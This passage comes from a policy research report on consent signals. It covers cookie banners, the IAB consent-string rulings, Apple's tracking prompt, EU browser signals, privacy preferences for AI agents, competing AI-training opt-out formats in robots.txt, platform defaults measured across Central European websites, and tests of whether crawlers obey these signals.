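Banner design also influences genuine answers. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 British websites and found that only 11.8 percent met three minimal legal conditions: no pre-ticked boxes, explicit consent, and refusal as easy as acceptance. In its experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, so the exact figure is uncertain, but *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) reached a similar conclusion after testing banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. It estimated that fewer than 0.1 percent of visitors would actively allow tracking for every purpose if no boxes were pre-ticked.

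Website owners choose the banner and earn more from advertising when visitors consent, so they have an incentive to use these designs. IAB Europe's members share that incentive. Its rules forbid false consent, but the 2020 findings suggest it did not enforce them well.

### Who is responsible for the string

In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority ruled that the framework broke the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It found that the string was personal data and that IAB Europe was a joint controller, meaning it shared legal responsibility for the data. It also found that banners gave visitors information too vague for valid consent. The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and demanded a plan to fix the framework. IAB Europe replied that it had only written a standard and never saw the strings.

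The case went to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2024 (C-604/22). It held that a TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as the visitor's internet address, even if IAB Europe cannot do so without help from others. An organisation that imposes binding rules on how its members record consent can be a joint controller without access to the data. But the court added that IAB Europe was not automatically responsible for what vendors did afterwards, such as targeting advertisements.

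The Market Court in Brussels annulled the Belgian decision in May 2025 for procedural errors, but reached much the same conclusions itself and upheld the fine. It held that IAB Europe shared responsibility for creating and using the strings, but not for the advertising auctions that followed. IAB Europe still runs the framework. Since the end of February 2026, new strings have had to record which vendors the banner disclosed to the visitor, so that a vendor can tell whether the visitor saw its name.

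Under these rulings, the steward of a signal that identifies people may be legally responsible for the records of their choices if it sets binding rules for recording them, even if other companies keep the records. The rulings would not usually apply to a robots.txt file, because it describes a website rather than a person, but they might apply to a registry that lists photographers by name.

### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

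Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to show its App Tracking Transparency prompt and get permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a number that advertisers use to recognise the same device in different apps. Apple controls the identifier and can remove apps from its store, whereas Microsoft could only ask websites to respect its default.

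Meta estimated that Apple's requirement that apps ask permission to track users would reduce its 2022 sales by about $10 billion. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 apps before and after the change and found that it made tracking with Apple's identifier much harder, but that apps contained about as many tracking tools as before. Nine apps used code from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba to generate a shared identifier of their own, which Apple's rules forbid. Apple can reliably block its own identifier, but it can stop other tracking methods only by catching the companies that use them.

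Competition authorities have objected to how Apple wrote the rules. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million for its conduct between April 2021 and July 2023. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy, but found the method neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not satisfy European consent law, so publishers had to show a second one. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice but could refuse it in one step. Apple also treated itself more favourably. It did not ask users' permission to collect data for its own advertising until a later version of its software, and then asked only once.

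Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also because it considered the double consent disproportionate. Germany's authority had said in a preliminary assessment that Apple applied stricter rules to other companies than to itself, and Apple offered to change its prompts.

Apple said it was disappointed by the French decision and noted that the authority had not ordered any specific changes. It said it would appeal the Italian decision, which it believes favoured advertising companies and data brokers over users' privacy. Apple maintains that its own apps don't need the prompt because they don't combine users' data with other companies' data. This may be true, but Apple also wrote the definition of tracking, and it sells advertising in its App Store.

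Apple's record partly supports the prediction about owners. Apple has kept a strict privacy rule for more than five years, although it loses little from the rule and developers bear most of the cost. It also had the power to exempt its own business and can end the system on its own. In October 2025 it warned that pressure from regulators might force it to withdraw the feature in Europe.

### The EU's proposal for browser signals

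In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving consent choices into the browser as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have required websites to accept machine-readable signals of consent or refusal, and larger browser makers to provide them. News media would have been exempt because they depend on advertising.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the article from its position on 18 June 2026. PPC Land reports that this followed lobbying by Google. That sequence alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because governments may have had other reasons for dropping the article. The European Parliament could still try to restore it in negotiations.

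Even a successful signal such as GPC would not remove every consent banner. According to PPC Land, a peer-reviewed study from May 2026, led by one of GPC's editors, concluded that the signal could reduce banners only partially, and only if regulators clarified how it fits European law. The terms "sell" and "share", which GPC uses, have no settled meaning in the GDPR. Websites that want consent would also still have a reason to ask for it, because a signal that can only express refusal cannot provide it.

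### Privacy preferences for AI agents

A browser can attach a refusal to every request because it sends all of them itself. But an AI agent that books a trip may give the user's name and travel dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent. The user usually knows only the first agent.

Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, examined how such a chain could carry a user's preferences. They first read the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Only 14 of the 29 products to which the question applied let users opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising, and only 6 of 30 let users refuse human review of their conversations. The companies documented the default for just 40 percent of the settings and actions the researchers found.

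They then built eight prototypes with two widely used protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Neither has a field for privacy preferences, so the researchers put GPC in a field for extra information.

In one prototype, a user asked for help planning a trip to Japan. The user's agent attached the preference to every message it sent to other agents and tools. The server did not save the trip to the user's profile, record the conversation or read the user's history, and the user received the same itinerary. In another prototype, a platform added an email tool and a behaviour tracker six months after the user had signed up. A check compared them with the user's original consent and kept both off until the user approved them.

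A third agent could book travel, buy a non-refundable ticket and send passport details to an airline. With the platform's default settings, four of its six actions went ahead without the user's approval. With preferences set, the agent had to ask before doing anything the user had not explicitly allowed, and it declined the action if the user was unavailable.

The researchers wrote the code on both ends, so the prototypes show that agents can pass on a user's preference but don't show whether other companies would obey it. In the product-research prototype, an agent gathered information about a phone from eight technology publishers and sent each one the user's preference. The publishers that honoured it stopped logging the requests, but the AI provider's log, which recorded every publisher the agent had contacted and what it had asked, was almost unchanged. When an agent runs on a company's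 servers, the user has to trust the company to delete the data. A new field in MCP would not change that, and the United States has no legal framework for AI agents that would give such a field the legal force California gave GPC.

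## Who defines the signals that opt websites out of AI training?

Global Privacy Control gives web users a single signal that about a dozen American states recognise. Website owners who want to keep their pages out of AI training have at least six formats to choose from, and these formats differ on what counts as training and whether search is a separate use.

The regional newspaper might want to appear in ordinary search results but stay out of both AI training and AI-written answers. Most of the formats can express only part of that preference.

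### One wish in six formats

AI companies invite owners to address them by name in robots.txt. Google's name for this purpose is Google-Extended:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

*Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google-Extended as a token through which site owners tell Google what it may do with the pages its ordinary crawlers collect. No crawler uses the name. A refusal covers the training of Google's Gemini models. It also covers grounding, in which a model draws on web pages while it writes an answer, in the Gemini apps and on Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. It does not cover the AI-written summaries in Google Search. Site owners can refuse those through Search Console, and Google's older controls on search excerpts also apply to them, according to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. Other companies ignore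 Google-Extended, so site owners also need rules for GPTBot and every other training crawler.

The Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) comes from a W3C community group, a forum that anyone can join and whose reports are not W3C standards. The newspaper's server sends a header with each page:

```
tdm-reservation: 1
```

This format lets owners reserve their rights under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. According to Keller, the format predates generative AI and is the only one in his comparison with no category for AI training. To refuse AI training, the newspaper would have to refuse all text and data mining, though it could link to a policy that offers licences.

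Cloudflare published Content Signals in September 2025 as an extra line for robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

This expresses the whole wish. Cloudflare's term "ai-input" covers grounding and similar uses.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) comes from the RSL Collective, an initiative driven largely by American publishers. Its line in robots.txt gives the address of a licence file:

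```
License: https://example.org/license.xml
```

In that file, the newspaper can permit search, prohibit the other two uses and ask for payment. Keller found that RSL covered more concepts than any rival vocabulary. It has a separate term for adding a page to an AI system's internal index.

The IETF's AI Preferences working group has two drafts. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define the terms. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, explain how to attach them to pages. Under these drafts the newspaper would write:

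```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

A server can also send the statement in a header. If two statements conflict, the refusal wins, unlike with ordinary robots.txt rules.

Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed the newest format in October 2026. It looks like a rule for a crawler, but the name stands for a use:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
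Disallow: /
```

This refuses training by every company that reads it, but the newspaper cannot use it to refuse AI-written answers.

| Signal | Who can change it | What the newspaper cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Google | A refusal of AI summaries in search, or any wish addressed to other companies |
| TDMRep | The W3C community group | A refusal of AI training that leaves search alone |
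| Content Signals | Cloudflare | Nothing in this example |
| RSL | The RSL Collective | Nothing in this example |
| IETF drafts | The IETF, by consensus | Nothing in this example, but the terms are not final |
| Kelley's token | Kelley can revise the draft; each company decides how to read it | Anything about search or AI-written answers |

A signal that depends on one company can also disappear. The start-up Spawning offered a file called ai.txt for the same purpose, but apparently stopped operating in the summer of 2025.

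Crawlers need new software to read the formats that express a website's full preferences. Google's robots.txt program ignores any line it does not recognise, according to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026). A "Content-Signal" or "Content-Usage" line therefore has no effect on a crawler that uses this program until the crawler's operator adds support.

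Similar terms can also have different meanings. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025) defines AI training for Cloudflare as training or fine-tuning any AI model. Keller and Thomson's definition for the IETF includes only generative models, which produce text, images or other content. A company that trained a spam filter on the newspaper's articles would violate a "no" under Cloudflare's definition but not under the IETF's.

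### Why the IETF group stalled

The IETF approved the group's charter in January 2025. The group planned to finish by August, when the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect. In May the group adopted a vocabulary from Open Future, Keller's think tank, as its starting point. Progress on the vocabulary stalled after a July meeting in London, and Keller attributes this mainly to three disputes.

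Publishers and search companies disagreed over whether a website could refuse AI uses and stay in the search index. Even people who wanted a search category struggled to define it. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record worries that a ban on generative features might rule out intelligent image cropping and that search companies might train general AI models under the guise of search. In one poll, 75 percent of participants voted to stop requiring excerpts to be "verbatim", so that search engines could translate them or read them aloud.

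In the September 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson define search as an application whose main purpose is to select pages and direct users to them. Each result must link to the original, and excerpts must help users judge whether it is relevant. AI-written summaries do not count as search. But a site that allows search also allows AI models to be trained on its pages, even if it otherwise refuses training, provided that those models serve only the search application. A newspaper that writes "train-ai=n, search=y" would therefore still let a search company train a ranking model on its articles, and would have no practical way to check that the company used the model only for search.

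The group also disagreed about uses of content after training. Publishers wanted to be able to refuse the use of their content in AI-written summaries that people read instead of the original article. At the April meeting, they cited data showing that crawling for AI answers was replacing traditional search traffic and reducing visits to small publishers. They also complained of garbled answers, such as "Frankenstein recipes". AI developers opposed a category for these uses. Public-interest groups also worried that it could give owners more control over published information than copyright does and limit users' freedom of expression.

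This category is also hard to define. The current draft exempts material that a user gives the model directly. If a reader pastes an article's address into a chatbot, the newspaper might regard the chatbot's visit as automated copying, while the reader might see it as ordinary browsing. The group has not decided which view to adopt.

The third dispute was over a category covering all automated analysis. Supporters argued that generative AI had arrived so quickly that owners could not opt out "before the damage was done", and that only a broad refusal would protect them from the next unexpected technology. Critics thought the category would restrict many legitimate uses. The September draft has no such category, so it offers no exact equivalent to TDMRep's blanket refusal.

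The European Commission made agreement harder in July 2025 when it published a voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309 and "any subsequent version" that the IETF shows to be technically feasible. Some participants took this as a sign that the EU might enforce whatever the group produced, and so spread European rules worldwide through a technical standard.

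Keller thinks the code's wording doesn't support this reading, partly because the vocabulary draft is not a version of RFC 9309. He seems to be right about the vocabulary, but Illyes and Thomson present their attachment draft as an update to RFC 9309, so the fear had some basis. That fear also gave companies a reason to fight over every word, since a definition they could tolerate in a voluntary signal might be much more burdensome if regulators enforced it.

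After meetings in Zurich and Montreal ended without agreement, the group's chairs cut the vocabulary to two categories at the end of 2025. In March 2026 they were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of the meeting.

The definition of training has changed repeatedly. At the end of 2025 it covered only foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In an April 2026 poll, participants favoured covering AI models in general, because a company might train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate content. The September draft narrowed the definition to generative models, but it included any model that someone makes available for generating content. This partly addresses the April concern, but the company would already have trained on the page by the time it made the model available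 for that use.

The September draft has categories for training, AI use and search, but Keller and Thomson warn that none of them has the group's consensus yet. Cooper (2026), who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group is close to settling the definition of training and has provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. It is still arguing about AI use.

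### The shared token of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour Kelley's token. Anthropic published no announcement that day, but Kelley told the IETF group that the company had "already started implementing support" (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*).

The token works with software that crawler operators already have. A robots.txt program takes a crawler's name and a page's address and checks whether the crawler may fetch the page. An AI company can run it once with its own crawler's name to decide whether to fetch the page, and again with the name "__usage_ai-training" to decide whether to train on it. The usual path rules apply, so the newspaper could refuse training on its articles but allow it on its press releases.

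The main exception is that a group for all crawlers, marked by an asterisk, does not apply to the token, so no robots.txt file written before the proposal expresses a preference under it. A refusal also doesn't stop crawlers from fetching the page, since the company may want it for search. This extends robots.txt beyond its original purpose. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that eight days earlier, Google had explained in a video that the file covers crawling and not the use of content.

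The four companies will not all read the token in the same way.

| Company | Start | What a refusal will cover | Existing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, and grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | Google-Extended stays and takes priority |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training | NoArchive and NoCache stop working as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" | Rules for GPTBot and its other crawlers stay |
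| Anthropic | No date | AI training, as in Kelley's draft | No change announced |

Google will treat a refusal as if the owner had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the file mentions Google-Extended separately, according to the company's explanation quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Suppose a magazine wanted the Gemini apps to cite its articles but did not want Google to train on them. With the refusal alone, it would lose the citations. If it also allowed Google-Extended, it would regain them but permit training. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and keep the citations.

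Microsoft will treat the token as a refusal of training only and offer a separate setting for grounding, which owners can choose page by page. A third option lets Microsoft's own products, such as its Copilot assistant, use a page for grounding, but not the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. The newspaper could use these settings to express its full preference, but they would apply only to Microsoft.

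Owners who already refuse Microsoft's AI uses will have to act. They rely on NoArchive and NoCache, page tags that Microsoft adapted for this purpose. NoArchive originally asked search engines not to show stored copies of a page, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining noarchive*, describes. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, lists the dates for the change:

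- On 15 December 2026, sites that use the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's dashboard for website owners.
- On 1 February 2027, Microsoft starts to follow the new preferences.
- On 1 March 2027, the old tags stop working as AI opt-outs. Pages without a new preference become available for grounding.
- On 30 September 2027, the temporary preferences expire.

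According to Sasson, once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on all the site's pages. The shared token appears to count as a new preference. If the newspaper had used NoArchive to keep its articles out of Copilot's answers, adding the token to refuse training could therefore remove its protection against grounding. To avoid this, the newspaper would need to set the grounding preference first.

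OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* does not explain what happens if a website owner refuses the token but allows GPTBot. Its phrase "foundational generative AI training" might also leave out later fine-tuning, which the IETF's definition includes. OpenAI has promised more details when it implements the signal.

### How a draft without standing can become the standard

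Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, which receives more than a thousand individual drafts a year. The status page for Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* carries the usual notice that the IETF has not endorsed the document and that it has "no formal standing". The working group has adopted the vocabulary and attachment drafts, but it had not considered this one when the companies announced their support.

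Cooper thinks the token may become the standard in practice anyway. Website owners have a good reason to add it if four of the largest AI companies obey it. Other crawler operators would then find the preference in millions of files, in a form their software can already mostly read. If the working group later chose a different format, it would have to persuade owners to change files that already worked. Robots.txt itself spread this way, 28 years before it became a proposed standard.

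Such a standard would be less stable than it looks, because Kelley's draft takes its definition of training from the vocabulary draft, which may change again, and no company has to follow the change. Although the companies share a format, each still decides what it means in its own products, and Google already interprets a refusal more broadly than Microsoft does.

The companies' best argument for the token is that it would be easy to use. Kelley's draft adds no new kind of line to robots.txt, so many existing crawlers could read the token with little extra work. Website owners would no longer have to write a separate rule for each AI company or update the file whenever a new crawler appeared. Cooper agrees that ease of use is the token's main advantage over the attachment draft, which can express the same refusal. Google adds that owners can start using the IETF's definition of training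 while the group still debates the other terms.

Cooper's main criticism is that the token has no counterpart for search. Google and Microsoft account for almost the entire web search market, and they could have used the IETF's search definition in the same way as its training definition. Owners could then have easily declared "yes" to search and "no" to training. An explicit "yes" would matter even though robots.txt allows everything that the owner doesn't refuse, because the IETF's definition of search excludes AI-written summaries. A company that adopted it would have to accept that permission for search didn't cover summaries. Without it, each search company can decide for itself whether it does.

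The companies adopted the definition of training before it was final, so the unfinished state of the search definition does not explain why they left it out. Cooper also points out that the industry's attention has moved from training to the use of content in answers. The companies have therefore agreed on a shared opt-out for the use that may matter less to publishers from now on.

### Keller's warning about the open process

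In January 2026, Keller warned that initiatives with narrower support might crowd out the IETF's open process. He was thinking of Cloudflare and RSL. Cloudflare can write a signal, offer it to the many websites it serves and also block crawlers, so its terms can spread much faster than a committee's. Cloudflare was also testing a system that charges crawlers for access.

RSL's versions support his concern. The first, in July 2025, drew on the IETF vocabulary, but the September version dropped that reference and adopted Cloudflare's terms. The November version mentions the IETF only as a possible source of further terms. RSL's visible supporters were mostly American publishers and companies that deliver websites' traffic, as Cloudflare does. Keller found little or nothing in RSL's documentation about users' rights or exceptions to copyright, whereas the IETF draft explicitly leaves such exceptions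 intact.

But Keller also notes that Cloudflare has released its policy into the public domain and said it wants to work with neutral standards bodies. In October 2025 it submitted Content Signals to the IETF group, and Tremante and Romm offered to replace their definition of search with the group's. RSL's specification leaves room for IETF terms. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind widely used free copyright licences, supports RSL, though Keller cautions that this does not mean it endorses all of RSL's choices.

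These replies show that Cloudflare and the RSL group are willing to cooperate, but they do not give researchers, libraries or AI developers a say in either system. However, Keller has a stake in the outcome, because the IETF group started from his think tank's proposal. The IETF group had also stalled before Cloudflare announced its signals, so Cloudflare did not create the gap that its signals filled.

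The October announcement is a bigger test of Keller's warning, although it came from AI companies rather than the publishers' side. It partly follows his advice to agree on a shared vocabulary and let several ways of attaching it coexist, since the token uses the group's definition of training. But the four companies now have less reason to compromise on search and AI use, because they can point to a working opt-out while those talks continue.

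This supports the prediction that a consortium is exposed to pressure from the largest implementers of its signal. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because there is no evidence that the companies stalled the group on purpose. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all been active in the group, while Cooper describes OpenAI's contributions as minimal. The companies also agreed to honour refusals that will deprive them of some training material, although most of them already offered a similar opt-out. Publishers failed to win a choice over AI search summaries from the IETF group, but a British regulator's order of June 2026 requires Google to offer it.

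## Who sets the opt-out on a given website?

Most owners of small websites never write these formats. The company that supplies their shop software, hosts their site or carries its traffic often generates robots.txt for thousands of customers at once. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, calls this delegated consent, meaning a signal that a platform sets for its users, who may not know about it. In October 2026 he crawled 3,445,751 reachable websites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and tried to work out who had set each opt-out.

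### How to tell who wrote a file

Lawenda counted a website as opting out if, for example, its robots.txt file disallowed a named AI crawler from the whole site or contained the signal "ai-train=no". He did not count files that disallow every crawler, because they don't mention AI.

He then compared each file with templates from companies that generate robots.txt for their customers. Some of these vendors refuse AI training unless the customer changes the setting, and he called these refusals vendor defaults. Others refuse only if the customer turns the setting on, which he called a vendor option. A file that matched no template but was byte-for-byte identical to one on another site that opted out probably came from a plugin or a copied list. He classed everything else as individual files. He used vendors' help pages and archived files to find out which settings were on by default, and he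 checked one platform by opening a trial shop.

Lawenda took his lists of websites from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that supplies much of the text for AI training. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely appears on the lists. To measure how many opt-outs this left out, he also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry's complete list. The other four registries do not publish theirs.

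### Defaults against switches

Only 45,837 of the listed sites, or 1.3 percent, opted out. National rates ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in Czechia. Vendor defaults accounted for 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of the Slovak ones, but only 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries.

| Vendor | What a customer must do to refuse | Share of its sites that refuse |
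|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | Nothing | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a Czech shop platform | Nothing | 60.3% to 67.0% in its three main countries |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Switch it on | 0.19% |

These vendors have different customers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the vendor's effect. But online shops probably have less reason than publishers to refuse AI training, and their owners' wishes seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

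Popular websites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. The opt-out rate was 31.3 percent among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000. Large sites often have staff who can make this decision, but they may also have more content that AI companies want.

### One setting and the Czech total

Of the reachable Czech sites on the list, 3.82 percent opt out, and Shoptet's template accounts for nearly four-fifths of those opt-outs. Without the template, the rate would be 0.84 percent, assuming none of those shops would have opted out otherwise. Lawenda's figures imply that Shoptet shops make up only about 5 percent of the Czech sites.

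The refusal was also recent. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops, and on 23 of them the line first appeared between early August and mid-September 2026. If other Czech sites changed little in that time, one software update more than quadrupled the national opt-out rate within about six weeks.

Nearly 40 percent of Czech Shoptet shops had no such line. That many owners seem unlikely to have switched off such a recent setting, so Shoptet may not have applied the default to every shop. Only about 1 percent had a line permitting all uses.

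Platforms also explain most of the difference between countries. In Lawenda's statistical model, Czech sites were 3.24 percentage points more likely to opt out than German ones. Controlling for each site's platform reduced that gap to 0.33 points and the Slovak gap from 2.36 points to 0.38. Czech law requires a machine-readable refusal for online content, while Slovak law does not specify a form. The two countries still have similar opt-out rates because Shoptet serves both. Five countries are too few to show whether the wording of the law has any effect of its own.

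### What the lists miss

In the Slovak random sample, 4.30 percent of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list. The list therefore missed about a third of the opt-outs. Nearly all of the difference came from sites that block CCBot.

The sample also weakens Lawenda's most striking result. Vendor defaults made up 71 percent of opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30 percent in the sample, where individual files made up 47 percent. The Czech figure of 78 percent may be too high for the same reason. But owners did not write all of the individual files, since 43 percent of those that Lawenda had labelled appeared to be software-generated.

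Cloudflare's low figure is probably an underestimate, because its managed file blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Of the 47 sites in the sample that used the file, 46 were missing from the Common Crawl list. But those 47 were only 0.6 percent of the reachable sites, so Cloudflare's option would reach nearly as many sites as a default only if the company served very few Slovak websites.

Lawenda wrote his hypotheses after a first look at the data, so he presents them as exploratory. He identified each site's platform from the same file that carries the opt-out, so shops that had replaced their platform's file counted as having no platform. This probably exaggerates the platforms' effect. But he could not see crawlers being blocked inside a company's network, where vendors may have even more influence.

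As a check, a language model without access to Lawenda's results labelled 300 sites, and its labels matched his on 299. This suggests that his program classifies simple lines in a file correctly, but a human check would have been stronger evidence, because a model and a program can make the same mistake.

### What Cloudflare asks its customers

In July 2025 Cloudflare began asking the owner of every new domain whether to allow AI crawlers, according to Gilbane (2025). It also introduced its managed robots.txt, because many of the site owners it dealt with had no time to write their own. Search Engine World's *Cloudflare Enters the Robots.txt Fray* reported that more than 3.8 million domains used the managed file.

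A site owner who switches on a managed file also lets the vendor make later decisions about it. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was adding a new term, "use=reference", to all its customers' existing managed files. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that the term tells crawlers they may index a page, quote excerpts and link back, but that summarising or reproducing the page would require a more permissive value. Customers had chosen a file that allowed search and refused training, and it now expressed a further preference without their doing anything. The file also blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, which has the side effect of restricting a source that researchers and archivists use.

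Cloudflare's original plan to block training crawlers and AI agents by default on new customers' pages with ads lasted less than two months. In August the company announced Bot Preference Sync, which writes robots.txt from the customer's choices in its dashboard. Lee's *Say it once* describes a new sign-up option, "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain", which sets AI training to "Disallow". Cloudflare adds no refusals for other new customers unless they ask.

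The sign-up option is less clear than a direct question, because an owner could refuse AI training while thinking only about advertising. Cloudflare also decides which crawlers count as training crawlers and updates their names in the file. An owner with a special arrangement with one AI company may have to switch the feature off and edit the file by hand. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* observes that robots.txt is changing from a document that technical staff maintain into the output of a commercial setting.

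Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these settings because it also runs a scheme through which AI companies pay publishers, and more refusals could lead more AI companies to negotiate. But its August change reduced the number of refusals it makes by default, so there is little sign that this interest determined its choice of defaults.

### Whose choice a default expresses

A default may be what owners want. Maho, another shop platform, also refuses training by default while allowing search and AI answers. Its *AI and crawlers* calls this the policy "most merchants want". Lee gives the opposite example of a furniture shop that wants AI companies to train on everything so that a chatbot will recommend its sofas.

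Lawenda's data cannot show which view is more common, because he studied files and did not ask owners what they wanted. Owners who leave a refusal in place, or never switch one on, may agree with that setting or may never have seen it. Lawenda suggests surveys or interviews to find out whether owners know about the setting.

Platforms that block no AI crawlers also make a choice for their customers. GoodBarber, which builds apps, acknowledges this in *Read, cite, train*. It had generated files that let in every AI crawler, and it told customers that "you never had a say". It has since given them four presets and let them edit the file.

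Keller points out that even a deliberate choice by the website's owner may not be the rightsholder's. For example, an online shop may use a manufacturer's product photos taken by a freelance photographer. Shoptet's default would opt those photos out of AI training, though neither the shop owner nor the photographer had made that decision. If the same photos appeared on a shop whose platform set no opt-out, AI companies could treat them as available for training.

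Delegated consent also makes a country's opt-outs easier to reverse. An AI company wanting to train on Czech shop pages would need to persuade Shoptet to change one setting rather than persuade thousands of shop owners individually. There is no evidence that any company has tried. Such a change might benefit speakers of smaller languages because, as Lawenda notes, these defaults affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text is available for training.

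### Whether a default is a legal reservation

Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive recognizes an opt-out only if rightsholders have "expressly reserved" their rights. Lawenda considers it unclear whether someone who leaves a default setting unchanged has done this, or whether a software company can do it for them.

The closest precedent is the photographer Robert Kneschke's case against LAION. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that the terms he relied on came from a photo agency. According to Lawenda, the Hamburg appeals court still treated the agency's reservation as Kneschke's own because the agency was his contractual licensee. In that court's view, then, someone other than the rightsholder can make a reservation. But the agency's business was licensing his pictures, whereas a shop platform mainly supplies software.

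Collecting societies, which manage rights for many musicians or authors, have a stronger claim to speak for rightsholders than platforms do. In a case decided in July by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, a society had used its website's legal notice to declare a reservation of rights for the works it represents. Its members' contracts expressly transfer to the society the right to use their music in AI systems. A shop owner who accepts a platform's default has usually given the platform no comparable authority.

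Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* shows that the managed file includes a sentence in capital letters stating that its restrictions are express reservations under Article 4. That sentence may help show that a refusal is express, but it cannot make a website's owner the rightsholder.

A default can also fail because of its form. In 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, as many vendor templates do. Polish law also requires metadata. A Budapest appeals court, by contrast, accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine.

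Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on Kneschke's case on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The ruling may not settle these questions, because the Hamburg court also found that LAION could rely on the scientific research exception, as Hogan Lovells explains, and rightsholders cannot opt out of that exception. The case also doesn't involve a platform default.

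If courts decide that defaults do not count, AI companies could reject them as advertisers rejected Microsoft's Do Not Track default. But a Shoptet owner who deliberately refused training and one who never opened the settings page publish the same line, so a crawler that ignored it would override the deliberate refusal along with the default. Shoptet could help by recording which owners had confirmed the setting, though crawlers would also need a way to read that record.

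### Disclosed default, prompt or no default

Lawenda compares three ways in which a platform could handle the setting.

| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Default refusal, with a notice explaining how to change it | Protects the most sites, including those whose owners would never act | Owners may miss the notice, and courts may not accept the refusal as theirs |
| Prompt at sign-up | Creates a record of an explicit decision | Misses existing customers unless the platform asks them too |
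| No default | Leaves the decision to the owner | Most owners do nothing, so their sites remain open to training |

Prompting the owner provides the best evidence of what they want, so it seems the best choice if the signal is meant to have legal force. But the prompt's wording matters, as cookie banners have shown. The platform would need to ask directly about AI training, make "yes" and "no" equally easy, and explain that refusing might affect whether AI assistants recommend the business. It would also need to ask again before adding a new term to the file. If existing customers don't reply, the platform must still either refuse on their behalf or leave their sites open.

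## Do AI companies obey the signals, and what makes them?

An opt-out in robots.txt protects a website only if crawlers obey it, whether the site's owner or a platform wrote the file. Researchers can test this by setting up websites that refuse crawlers in robots.txt and recording which crawlers fetch the pages anyway.

### Tests on researchers' own websites

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, ran two websites for six months from September 2024. One site's robots.txt file used an asterisk to refuse all crawlers, and the other's refused AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, is supposed to open pages when someone asks ChatGPT about them. It visited once without reading the file, although the researchers had not asked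 ChatGPT anything.

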